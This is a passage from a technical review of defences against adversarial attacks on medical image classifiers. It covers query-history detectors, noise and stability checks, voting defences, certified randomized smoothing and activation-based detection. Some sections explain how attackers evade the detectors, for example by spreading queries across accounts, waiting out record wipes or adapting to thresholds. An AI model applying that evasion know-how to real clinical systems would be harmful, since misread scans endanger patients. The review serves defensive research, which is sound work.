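To compare images, the layer uses the structural similarity measure, SSIM, which Zhou Wang and others published in 2004. SSIM takes a small patch from the same place in both images and calculates

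$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is the average brightness of a patch, σ² is its variance, and σ_xy is the covariance, which is large when the two patches get brighter and darker in the same places. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by zero and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The image score is the average over all patches and equals 1 when the images are identical.

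Suppose a patch has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If an attacker moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 in a pattern unrelated to the picture, the covariance between the original and altered patches stays at 0.01, while the altered patch's variance rises from 0.01 to 0.0101. The score is then 0.0209 / 0.0210, or about 0.995. An unrelated patch with the same average and spread has a covariance of zero with the original and scores about 0.04, and the layer relies on this difference in scores.

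The layer detected 99.5% of attempts to generate new adversarial examples. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, a follow-up paper by Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), describes one case in which it detected the attack at step 12 of 100. The layer stopped none of the adversarial examples that already existed, because each arrives as a single image with no history of related queries.

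The 99.5% figure comes from tests with the same gradient-based attacks as in the autoencoder tests. Anyone who has the gradient can run these attacks on their own computer without sending the hospital any queries. The test therefore shows that the layer recognises a run of near-identical images, but it's weaker evidence about attackers who must query the classifier, since they choose their images differently. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues reported no false-alarm rate, and they described choosing the thresholds as the difficult part, because these depend on the dataset, the attack and the similarity measure.

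### Giving a wrong answer on purpose

The layer returns a different class to make attackers think they have succeeded. An attacker who believes this stops early, with an image that doesn't fool the classifier. This makes some sense as a way to deceive a fraudster.

Returning a different class is a bad response in a clinic. When the only classes are "cancer" and "no cancer", it means giving the opposite diagnosis, so a false alarm turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The follow-up paper reports that the layer has "no impact" on ordinary accuracy, which is 85.1% on clean images with or without it. (The autoencoder in front of the network lowered accuracy to 70.0%.) But this can only be true if the layer never raises a false alarm. If it raised one on 10% of ordinary images, accuracy would fall to about 78%, and the doctor would have no sign that anything was wrong.

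The researchers mention other possible responses, such as blocking the user or running a second model. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) considered having an online service ban attackers' accounts or send them misleading answers, but chose to reject suspicious queries, partly because a false alarm then does little harm. A hospital could do the same and pass the image to a radiologist with a note that the software had rejected it.

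### Detectors for online services

Computer scientists call this approach stateful detection, because the defence remembers earlier queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual parts of such a defence as a classifier, a way of summarising each image, a store of past queries and a similarity threshold. The best-known detectors differ mainly in how they summarise the image. Their designers tested them on digits, road signs and everyday photographs, not on medical scans.

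*PRADA* (2018), an early detector, was aimed at people who query a model to train a copy of it, which can then serve as the substitute in a transfer attack. PRADA measures how far each query is from the nearest earlier one of the same class, and checks whether these distances follow a bell curve, as those of ordinary queries roughly do. It needs at least 100 queries to run this check. On handwritten digits, it detected two copying methods after 120 to 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA misses several newer copying methods, including one that queries the model with ordinary pictures from another collection.

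Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that a picture and a slightly rotated or brightened copy get similar numbers. Their detector averages the distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours among the same user's earlier queries. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary training images.

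One attack took an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, while another took 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 neighbours and resets after each detection. The attacks still succeeded every time, but the defence cancels the account at each detection, so an attacker needs at least a few hundred accounts to fool the classifier once.

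The learned summary improved detection when the attacker disguised the queries. Against the most effective disguise, the full detector raised 97 alarms per successful attack, while a version that compared raw pixels raised 12. SSIM also compares pixels in matching positions, so the breast-tissue layer may well be similarly weak at detecting disguised queries.

Blacklight compares each image with all earlier ones, regardless of which account sent them. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the image into overlapping strips and runs each strip through a hash function like those used in digital signatures. The rounding keeps most tiny changes from altering the hashes. Fifty of the hashes become the image's fingerprint, and Blacklight rejects the query if more than half of them match those of any earlier image.

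Blacklight, a detection system built by Li, Shan and colleagues, detected every attack they tried, usually within two to seven queries, and falsely flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. When it rejected the queries it had flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

Blacklight did worse in later tests. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker who adapted to the detector succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, a similar system. An attacker can learn a little about the detector's threshold from each rejection. Blacklight also flagged only 3% of the queries from one attack that did not adapt, though it had flagged 94.9% of that attack's queries on ImageNet in its designers' test. This may be partly because the designers' test required the attacker to produce a particular wrong class, while the later test accepted any wrong class.

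Newer detectors look at the whole series of queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues link each query to the most similar earlier one and look for large, orderly clusters. This reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate to 4.08%, with false alarms on 0.04% of ordinary queries, but it took about 20 queries to detect an attack. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) study how the images change between successive queries instead of comparing the images directly.

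### CT slices and repeat X-rays

All of these detectors assume that ordinary users rarely send near-identical images, but hospitals routinely do. A CT scan is a stack of images taken a millimetre or so apart, and a patient in intensive care may have a chest X-ray every morning.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A hospital sends a 300-slice chest CT to a classifier that reads one slice at a time. Neighbouring slices have an SSIM of 0.95, slices two apart 0.91, and slices three apart 0.86. The layer counts an alarm whenever a new image scores above 0.90 against an earlier one, and acts once a user has ten alarms. The second slice sets off one alarm, and every later slice sets off two:

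$$1 + 2 \times 5 = 11 \text{ alarms by slice 7}$$

The layer returns the opposite diagnosis on 294 of the 300 slices, from slice 7 onwards. If the patient has a tumour on slices 140 to 150, the software reports those slices as healthy and most of the healthy slices as diseased.

Raising the threshold to 0.96 would let this scan through. It would also let through an attacker who changed each pixel by 0.03 instead of 0.01, because the patch from the SSIM example would then score 0.959.

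Repeat X-rays cause the same problem more slowly. If 40 patients each have one X-ray a day for ten days, and half of the 360 repeats resemble an earlier image closely enough to set off an alarm, there will be 180 false alarms in 400 images, or 45%. At the 0.1% rate found on unrelated photographs, there would be less than one false alarm.

None of these studies measured false alarms on scans, but some evidence comes from similar kinds of images. The PRADA study simulated a car photographing the same road sign as it approached, and the threshold needed to catch one of the attacks produced many false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) used stills from a fixed camera, which are among the everyday pictures most like CT slices. The table shows how many of 100 series each detector flagged, with 50 queries in each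 series.

| Series | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned | Two-stage detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise added | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

With its default settings, Blacklight flagged almost every series of stills. Tuning removed the false alarms but also more than half of the detections.

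Lee and colleagues propose a two-stage detector. It first gathers similar queries, then lists the classifier's probabilities for them in order and tests whether each value depends on earlier ones. During an attack the values do, because the attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. The probabilities for camera stills vary without this dependence.

The perfect score probably wouldn't hold for CT. As the slices pass through a tumour, the probability might go 0.03, 0.11, 0.34, 0.71, 0.90, 0.88, 0.62, 0.25 (these numbers are also invented). Each value is related to the one before, so both stages could flag a legitimate scan. The detector from Li and Zhang's group has a similar problem because it looks for clusters, and 300 linked slices also form a large one, though it considers the cluster's shape as well.

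More simply, a detector could use the DICOM header to treat all the slices of one scan as a single query and to expect repeat X-rays of the same patient. But an attacker could then label a series of attack images as one scan, so the exemption is safe only if the header can be trusted, which again requires the digital signature.

### Attackers who leave no trail

A record of queries helps only if the attacker builds the attack by querying the protected service. White-box attackers don't, and neither do transfer attackers who train their substitute on public images. Someone who buys the same commercial product could also develop the attack on their own copy, and the hospital's record would contain no sign of it until the finished image arrived.

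Chen and colleagues accept this and suggest combining their detector with adversarial training, using attacks computed on several other networks. In their test, this training cut the success rate of FGSM transfer attacks from 73.8% to 14.4%, but nearly doubled the error rate on clean pictures, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

Detectors that keep a separate record for each user are also weak against an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts. PRADA fails against this, as its designers acknowledge. Chen's group rely on each account requiring something in limited supply, such as a valid phone number or credit card, so a free skin-cancer app that asks only for an email address would get little protection. A hospital may have the opposite problem. If its archive sends every doctor's images under one account, the detector treats the whole hospital as one user.

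A limit on the number of queries needs fewer resources than any detector and can't misclassify a CT scan as an attack, although it has to be high enough to let a whole scan through. Such limits used to look like a strong defence. If an app accepted 20 photographs a day from each account, the faster attack in Chen's test, which took 14,720 queries, would need about two years on one account. At the 1,800 queries a minute that Google's image service allowed in 2019, it would need about eight minutes.

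Later attacks need fewer queries. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), starting from a pattern prepared on a substitute model cut the average number of queries against an ImageNet classifier from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the tested images fooled it within 12. The attack allowed large perturbations, up to 16/255, but 12 queries is within any reasonable daily limit. It is also too few to trigger several of the detectors, since Lee's needs 15 similar queries, Chen's needs 50 neighbours and PRADA needs 100. Blacklight could in principle react in time.

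### Storage, search and privacy

The breast-tissue layer compares each new image with all the earlier ones, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of queries. Ten thousand images require about 50 million. Li, Shan and colleagues needed 23 minutes on a six-core server to compare one 224 by 224 colour image directly with a million others. Checking an image against 100,000 earlier ones by fingerprint took a few milliseconds.

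Fingerprints also take less space. A million of them fit in 2 gigabytes, while a million small greyscale images at one byte per pixel take about 50. CT slices are usually 512 by 512 pixels at two bytes per pixel, so a million would take over 500 gigabytes. Keeping full images may not be a burden for a hospital, which already stores its scans in the PACS, but an outside company that reads images for many hospitals would have to build a second archive.

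That archive is a privacy risk as well as an expense. The layer's record links a user, a medical image and a diagnosis, and the company must keep scans it could otherwise delete after reading them. Chen and colleagues stored 256 numbers instead of each picture partly because, as they warned, users' images should not be kept longer than necessary. Hashes should reveal even less, because they are hard to turn back into an image. *Counter-Samples* (2025) proposes a way to defend against query attacks without keeping any record of queries.

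Another option is to wipe the record regularly. Blacklight's designers suggest doing so every day or two, which would also prevent an X-ray from triggering an alarm because it resembles one submitted before the wipe. But an attacker can wait for each wipe before continuing. In their simulation with daily wipes, the fastest such attack took 1,092 days, but it needed 1,125 queries. An attack that needed only 12 queries could finish in less than two weeks.

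## Does a prediction that shifts under small changes reveal an attacked image?

A transfer attacker can send a hospital a single finished image, so there is no series of queries to detect. A prediction-stability check can still test that image. It makes slightly altered copies by adding noise, blurring or covering part of the picture, then compares the classifier's predictions. If these small changes alter the diagnosis, somebody may have tampered with the original image.

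### Why attacked images can be unstable

A classifier in effect sorts all possible images into regions, one for each diagnosis, separated by borders called decision boundaries. Attackers want to keep their changes small, so many attacks stop soon after crossing a boundary. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, argue that an attacked image therefore lies close to the boundary, where small changes easily alter the diagnosis.

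The linear classifier from the first section shows the effect. It gave the clean image a score of −2.51, a probability of 0.075. Adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each pixel typically moves the score by 224 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.07 and the probability by half a percentage point. If an attacker raises the score only to +0.05, a probability of 0.51, the same noise typically moves the probability by 1.7 percentage points and changes the answer back to "no disease" in nearly one try out of four.

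But an attacker who uses the full budget of 0.01 moves the image to +2.51, as far from the boundary as the clean image was. Noise then changes both images' probabilities by the same small amount, so the check doesn't separate them.

The decision boundary of a deep network also bends. *MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) cites evidence that it curves more sharply as training goes on, and that attacked images tend to sit in small, isolated pockets of the wrong region. Most random steps from inside such a pocket lead back to the right diagnosis, which may be why noise often restores the original answer instead of just making the prediction fluctuate.

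### Comparing two answers

The best-known stability check is feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu and others proposed in 2017. As Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, a program makes a simpler copy of the image by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels. The classifier then classifies both versions, and the program flags the image if the two predictions differ by more than a threshold.

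Rounding, smoothing and compression can also clean images, but here the diagnosis still comes from the original image, so patients whose images pass the check get equally accurate diagnoses.

Liu and colleagues measured the difference between the answers with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also appears in TRADES. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.92 for an image and 0.90 for its smoothed copy. The divergence is about 0.002. If the probability falls from 0.92 to 0.30 instead, the divergence is

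$$0.92\ln\frac{0.92}{0.30} + 0.08\ln\frac{0.08}{0.70} \approx 0.86$$

Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Their threshold for this method was 0.319, so the program would pass the first image and flag the second.

They tried nine kinds of change on everyday photographs from ImageNet, against three attacks: FGSM; BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps, much as PGD does; and Carlini-Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The table shows the share of attacked images that some of these checks flagged, and the share of clean images they flagged by mistake.

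| Change to the copy | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | BIM | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 98% | 45% | 44% | 29% |
| Median smoothing | 99% | 77% | 53% | 12% |
| Maximum smoothing | 96% | 71% | 88% | 21% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 100% | 41% | 9% | 33% |
| Shift by one pixel | 100% | 78% | 32% | 9% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 96% | 74% | 58% | 10% |

The checks found nearly all the Carlini-Wagner images and did much worse on the others. That fits the linear example, because an attack that looks for the smallest change leaves the image just over the boundary, while BIM can go on pushing. With rounding, the BIM images were more stable than the clean ones, so a clean photograph was over three times as likely to set off the alarm. (The budget for FGSM and BIM was 0.1, which the study calls low. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, it was 25 grey levels.)

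No single change worked against all three attacks, so Liu and colleagues trained a small network to judge an image from all nine differences together. It found 94% of the attacked images, and 92% of the images it flagged were attacked. Half the test images were attacked, so it must have wrongly flagged about 8% of the clean photographs. These results are for the same three attacks the network was trained on.

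A defender can also leave the image unchanged and compare the classifier's prediction with that of a second classifier trained for the same task. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, write that a 2019 method of this kind works well only against large, mostly visible perturbations, and that an attacker can target the second model too. The attacker may not need to, because attacks transfer so well between similar pre-trained networks that both would often give the same wrong diagnosis.

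### Covering part of the image

Li and colleagues used a sliding mask. A small block covers one part of the image at a time, moving from left to right and from top to bottom, and the classifier reads the picture at every position. They then calculate

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(-\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of mask positions and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of class *j* with the mask at position *i*. The part in brackets is the entropy, a measure of how undecided the classifier is. With two classes it is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when each has half. A high average counts as a sign of attack.

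The test used nine attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday pictures measuring 32 by 32 pixels. Detection accuracy was above 62% in most cases and reached 96.5% at best, where guessing would give 50%. Images from PGD and three similar attacks had entropies close to those of clean images and were harder to spot.

This may be because the formula measures how unsure the classifier is rather than how much its answer changes when the mask moves. When an attack produces a confident wrong answer, as PGD did in the tests by Finlayson's group, the prediction can have low entropy at every mask position.

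The method would have further problems in medicine. With two classes, a probability of 0.987 gives an entropy of 0.1, the default threshold in the study, so a classifier that assigned a diagnosis 95% probability would trigger the alarm on an ordinary scan. A mask of 7 by 7 pixels also covers about 5% of such a small image. A mask covering the same share of an X-ray could hide the whole nodule, and the diagnosis should then change even without an attack.

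### A noise test for radiology

In October 2026 Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska reported much better results with plain noise on medical images. Their detector works like this:

1. The classifier reads the image as it arrived and gives a probability of disease.
2. A program adds Gaussian noise to the image and the classifier reads it again. The program does this eight times and takes the median, so that one unlucky pattern of noise can't decide the result.
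3. If the probability has moved by more than a threshold, the program flags the image.

The standard threshold is twice the standard deviation of the changes in prediction that noise causes on clean images. In a hypothetical example where that standard deviation is 0.04, the threshold is 0.08. A clean X-ray whose prediction moves from 0.93 to 0.91 passes, and an attacked one whose prediction moves from 0.62 to 0.15 fails. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 5% of clean images would fail.

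The researchers tested three networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and ViT-B16, a vision transformer. The images were chest X-rays of children, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, each classified as healthy or diseased. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and PGD with budgets from 0.001 to 0.01, and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips the answer. Each cell below shows the share of attacks detected, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged, both averaged over the four attacks.

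| Network | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1%, 2.5% | 97.9%, 2.2% | 93.0%, 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3%, 3.7% | 98.1%, 1.8% | 93.7%, 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2%, 4.0% | 94.1%, 2.2% | 89.0%, 2.3% |

Overall, the detector found 94.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images. The best result was 99.8%, for DeepFool on brain scans, and the worst was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs. On every network, it outperformed a check that applies the Mahalanobis distance to activity inside the network. The detector needs no training and runs the classifier only nine times per image.

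#### Which images counted

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska excluded every image that the classifier had misclassified before the attack, and every attack that failed. Many attacks failed, since FGSM flipped only 71% of the diagnoses, and DeepFool flipped 62.6% on the InceptionV3 networks.

Leaving out failed attacks is defensible, since they do no harm to the patient, but excluding misread images is harder to justify because a clinic can't know which ones they are. A further test included both, using ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays and a threshold chosen by hand. On all 624 test images, the detector found 86.1% of the attacked versions and flagged 3.0% of the clean ones. When the researchers kept only the 429 X-rays on which the classifier had come within 0.2 of the correct answer, detection rose to 98.0% and false alarms fell to 1.8%. They suggest that a clinic could rely on the software only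 where it is confident. On these figures, that would send nearly a third of the patients to a doctor.

The choice of attack makes the detector look better than either exclusion does. The iterative attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, which leaves the image just over the decision boundary, where noise has the most effect. The October results don't show how the detector would do on confident wrong answers like those in Finlayson's tests, and its low scores for BIM on everyday photographs are a reason to doubt that it would do well.

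The noise also needed tuning. A standard deviation of 0.03 was the best single setting, but the best value for a particular network and type of image ranged from 0.02 to 0.05. Against DeepFool, the best value was 0.01. The published averages appear to use the best value in each case, but a clinic wouldn't know in advance which attack to tune for.

#### Would it survive an attacker who knew about it?

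The paper claims an "inability to craft an adaptive attack" on the detector, arguing that an attack that resists noise is hard to make, but it reports no attempt to make one. Its evidence is that after noise of 0.03 was added, an X-ray still had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.837 to the original, while an FGSM perturbation of 0.01 had an SSIM of only 0.137 to the original perturbation. So the noise obscures the attack's pixel pattern. But in the linear classifier, noise of that size moves the score by only 0.07, while the attack moves it by 5.02.

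Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* that attackers have often got round random defences without proven robustness by averaging over the randomness. Until someone tests this detector against that attack, 94.8% is best read as its detection rate against attackers who don't know it exists.

### Voting over noisy copies

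A flagged image still needs a diagnosis, and noisy copies of it could supply one if noise tends to restore the right answer. MedRDF, a 2021 system from Xu, Zhang and Zhang, makes 10,000 noisy copies of each image, cleans each copy with a simple filter, and runs the existing classifier on all of them. It returns the most common diagnosis, or no answer if the top two are too close for a statistical test to separate.

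Xu and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays showing COVID-19, another viral pneumonia or neither, and on DermaMNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel skin images covering seven diagnoses. The figures are for ResNet-18 attacked with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Defence | X-ray, clean | X-ray, attacked | Skin, clean | Skin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| MedRDF | 91.2% | 89.6% | 69.0% | 64.1% |
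| PGD training | 95.2% | 65.0% | 71.7% | 55.1% |
| TRADES | 87.6% | 71.4% | 68.7% | 64.4% |

(The comparison with other defences gives MedRDF's clean accuracy on X-rays as 95.6%, but elsewhere the study lists that figure for a different filter.)

The filter is essential. When the researchers added Gaussian noise but did not filter the images, accuracy on unattacked X-rays fell to 28.8%, worse than guessing among three diagnoses, because the classifier had not been trained on noisy images.

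MedRDF looks far better than adversarial training on X-rays, but the attacks were computed on the bare classifier, without the noise, filter or vote. The adversarially trained networks presumably faced attacks aimed directly at them. In one series with ResNet-50 and heavier noise, MedRDF's accuracy was 50.0% on clean X-rays and 73.0% on X-rays attacked at 16/255. Because the attack raised accuracy, it was plainly not aimed at the full system, which suggests that the test was too easy.

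The margin of the vote can also help catch errors on images that haven't been attacked. Xu and colleagues compute a score by multiplying the number of possible diagnoses by the winner's lead over the runner-up, then dividing by the number of copies. With three diagnoses, 7,000 votes against 2,000 gives 3 × 5,000 / 10,000 = 1.5. They accept diagnoses that score 1 or more and send the rest to a doctor. On clean X-rays with ResNet-50, the system got 8.6% wrong. Most of these errors scored below 1 (7.2% of all X-rays), so the system would have accepted a wrong diagnosis for 1.4%. Another 0.6% were right but scored below 1, so doctors would have had few correct answers to recheck.

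Using 100 copies instead of 10,000 cut the time per X-ray from 3.8 seconds to 0.1 seconds and lowered accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack only slightly, from 90.4% to 89.2%. At the same speeds, a CT scan of 300 slices would take 30 seconds instead of 19 minutes.

### From a vote to a proof

Unlike the other defences discussed so far, one version of voting comes with a mathematical guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if the noise is Gaussian and the winning diagnosis gets a large enough share of the votes, no change below a certain size can alter the result. This holds for any network and any method of attack.

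The size here is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that the network gives the winning diagnosis on a random noisy copy. The certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. It gives the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve below which a share *p* of the values lie. For *p* = 0.5 it is 0, for 0.84 about 1, and for 0.99 about 2.33. (This is the formula for two classes. With more, it still holds as a cautious version that counts all the other votes as going to one rival.)

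The argument asks how the network could behave in the worst case. Suppose it says "pneumonia" for 99% of noisy copies. The copies form a cloud around the image, and 1% of that cloud lies in the "healthy" region. An attacker would like that 1% to be placed so that a small move of the image brings in as much "healthy" as possible. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst placement is a flat boundary 2.33σ away, directly in the attacker's path. Moving the image by a distance *d* reduces the share of "pneumonia" votes to

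$$\Phi\left(2.33 - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

which reaches one half when *d* = 2.33σ. For any shorter move "pneumonia" keeps its majority, and no real network can do worse than this one. They also proved that the vote share alone can't support a larger radius.

A clinic never sees the original of an altered image, but the guarantee also applies to the image it receives. If that image has a radius of 0.58, the classifier gives the same answer for every image within that distance. This includes the original if the attacker changed it by less than 0.58.

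#### How far 0.58 goes

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. An attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly over a 224 by 224 image can move each pixel by

$$\frac{0.58}{\sqrt{50{,}176}} = \frac{0.58}{224} \approx 0.0026$$

or about two-thirds of one grey level out of 255. The attacks in Mouton's experiments had a budget of 4/255, or four grey levels per pixel. At this image size, such a change has an L2 distance of 224 × 4/255 ≈ 3.5, six times the certified radius. The guarantee doesn't cover it.

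Adding more votes won't raise the certified radius to 3.5. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same diagnosis, the largest radius anyone can certify with 99.9% confidence is a little under four standard deviations of the noise, or about 0.95 at this noise level. A radius of 3.5 would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.9, almost the full range from black to white.

The guarantee is more useful against a concentrated change. If an attacker alters only 100 pixels, it still holds when each changes by 0.058, or 15 grey levels. The same radius also allows a larger change per pixel when the whole image is smaller. On a 28 by 28 pixel image, a radius of 0.58 covers a change of five grey levels in every pixel. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images make up for some of this disadvantage because they stay readable under heavier noise, but that is less likely to hold for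 a lesion a few pixels wide.

#### Certified results on medical images

Dhar and colleagues applied smoothing to chest X-rays from a large American collection and to skin images. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the system classifies correctly, with proof that no change within that radius would alter the result. At a radius of 0, this is the accuracy without an attack.

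| Method and noise | X-ray, 0 | X-ray, 0.5 | X-ray, 1.0 | Skin, 0 | Skin, 0.5 | Skin, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 77.4% | 43.5% | 15.7% | 94.6% | 53.2% | 10.5% |
| Plain smoothing, σ = 1.0 | 66.4% | 42.9% | 22.8% | 84.7% | 54.3% | 21.2% |
| HyCAS, σ = 0.25 | 81.6% | 61.9% | 38.6% | 97.2% | 60.5% | 35.4% |
| HyCAS, σ = 1.0 | 71.7% | 60.6% | 41.4% | 88.2% | 61.9% | 38.5% |

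HyCAS, their own method, also adds noise inside the network and limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change. It performed better throughout. Even so, at a radius of 0.5, which is just over half a grey level per pixel on a 224 by 224 image, it certified a correct answer for only about six in ten X-rays.

Raising the noise from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by about ten percentage points with either method. It increased the share of X-rays certified at the larger radius by 7 points with plain smoothing and 3 points with HyCAS. For a hospital where attacks are rare, these gains don't justify the loss of accuracy.

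Two of the study's results call for caution. It reports that plain smoothing with σ = 0.25 certified 15.7% and 10.5% of images at a radius of 1.0, but the largest radius this method should be able to certify from 100,000 copies is 0.95. It also reports 97.2% clean accuracy for HyCAS on skin images in these tests but 74.6% on the same collection in its tests against attacks, presumably because the set-ups differed.

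In those attack tests, HyCAS was 86.9% accurate on chest X-rays under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 74.2% for adversarial training. If the images measured 224 by 224, a change of that size lies far outside every certified radius in the table, so the 86.9% is a test result that the certificates don't guarantee. Dhar and colleagues say it is difficult to turn an L2 guarantee into protection against per-pixel attacks, and they list better per-pixel certificates as future work.

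*SafeMed-R1* (2025) extends the technique to a newer kind of medical AI, a model that answers written questions about medical images. The method adds noise to copies of the image and takes the model's most common answer.

#### What the guarantee costs

Each certificate in the 2019 work required 100,000 runs of the network, which took 15 seconds for a tiny CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. *RRISE* (2026) puts the processor time for certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images at more than 1,500 hours. Certifying a CT scan of 300 slices would take about nine hours at 110 seconds per slice.

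A clinic could skip the certificates and use only the majority vote. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues got an answer in 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer for 12% of ordinary photographs. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%. An attacker can raise that rate by bringing the vote close to a tie, and so make even a system with guarantees send patients back to the queue.

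Newer methods need less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) certified CIFAR-10 pictures on a hobbyist's computer, the Raspberry Pi 4, using 10,000 copies of each. Those pictures have about a fiftieth as many pixels as a 224 by 224 X-ray.

The network also has to learn to classify noisy images, so unlike MedRDF, this method usually requires retraining. Even with retraining, accuracy on unattacked ImageNet photographs fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

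*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. In medicine, the plainest reason is that a certificate only covers whether the prediction stays the same. A smoothed classifier that misses a tumour can still have a large certified radius for its "healthy" prediction. A certificate also does not cover an X-ray that an image generator has redrawn.

### Settling for a probability

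*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, July 2026) proposes measuring probabilistic robustness, the chance that a diagnosis stays correct when the image is changed at random. To estimate it, a computer alters the image at random many times and counts the correct diagnoses. If 990 out of 1,000 are correct, the estimate is 0.99. This is easier than testing the worst case, which requires computing an attack or proving that no change within a limit can produce a wrong diagnosis.

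They argue that this is closer to what happens in hospitals, where cameras go out of focus and equipment wears out. On the PathMNIST tissue slides, a ResNet-18 was 90.68% accurate on clean slides. Its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% when the slides were out of focus and 40.20% under motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate but hardly more robust to motion blur, at 40.74%.

If ordinary blur can change as many diagnoses as these figures show, a slightly out-of-focus slide may already be near a decision boundary, and a stability check may wrongly flag it as attacked.

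Probabilistic robustness is a very weak defence against attack. For the linear classifier's image, the diagnosis stays the same under practically 100% of random changes of 0.01 per pixel, but FGSM flips it with changes of the same size.

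## Do signals inside the network reveal an attacked image?

A stability check compares only the classifier's outputs, so it can miss an attack that produces a confident wrong diagnosis. Behaviour monitoring examines values inside the network instead. Each layer consists of many units called neurons. A neuron combines numbers from the previous layer into one output, called its activation. DenseNet-121, for example, reduces an X-ray to 1,024 activations before its last step turns them into probabilities of disease.

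That last step discards most of the information. Suppose a much smaller network has two activations at this point and adds them to get its score. Scans of patients with pneumonia give activations of about 3 and 3, so the score is 6 and the probability is 0.998. An attacked scan of healthy lungs might give 6 and 0. The score and probability are the same, but no real case of pneumonia produces those activations, so a detector that compares them with activations from earlier patients can flag the scan.

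In *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, Li and Zhu argue that detecting attacks from a network's activations should work especially well in medicine. Staff take X-rays in standard positions with standard exposures, so clean images produce similar activations. In their example, a perturbation too faint to see in the X-ray showed up as obvious noise in DenseNet-121's first block of layers, and they expect such noise to grow from layer to layer.

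### Distance from the clean average

The simplest detector records the activations for many clean images, works out the average, and flags any image that lies too far from it. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(y) = \sqrt{(y-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(y-\mu)}$$

Here *y* is the list of activations for the new image, and μ is the average list for clean images. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together.

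For example, two activations might each have a standard deviation of 1 across clean images and a correlation of 0.9. One image is 2 above average on both, and another is 2 above on the first and 2 below on the second. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second image has a Mahalanobis distance of 8.9, compared with 2.1 for the first, because clean images almost never combine a high first activation with a low second one.

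Li and Zhu's detector, called MGM (multivariate Gaussian model), fits a bell curve in 1,024 dimensions to the clean activations and calculates how probable a new image is under it:

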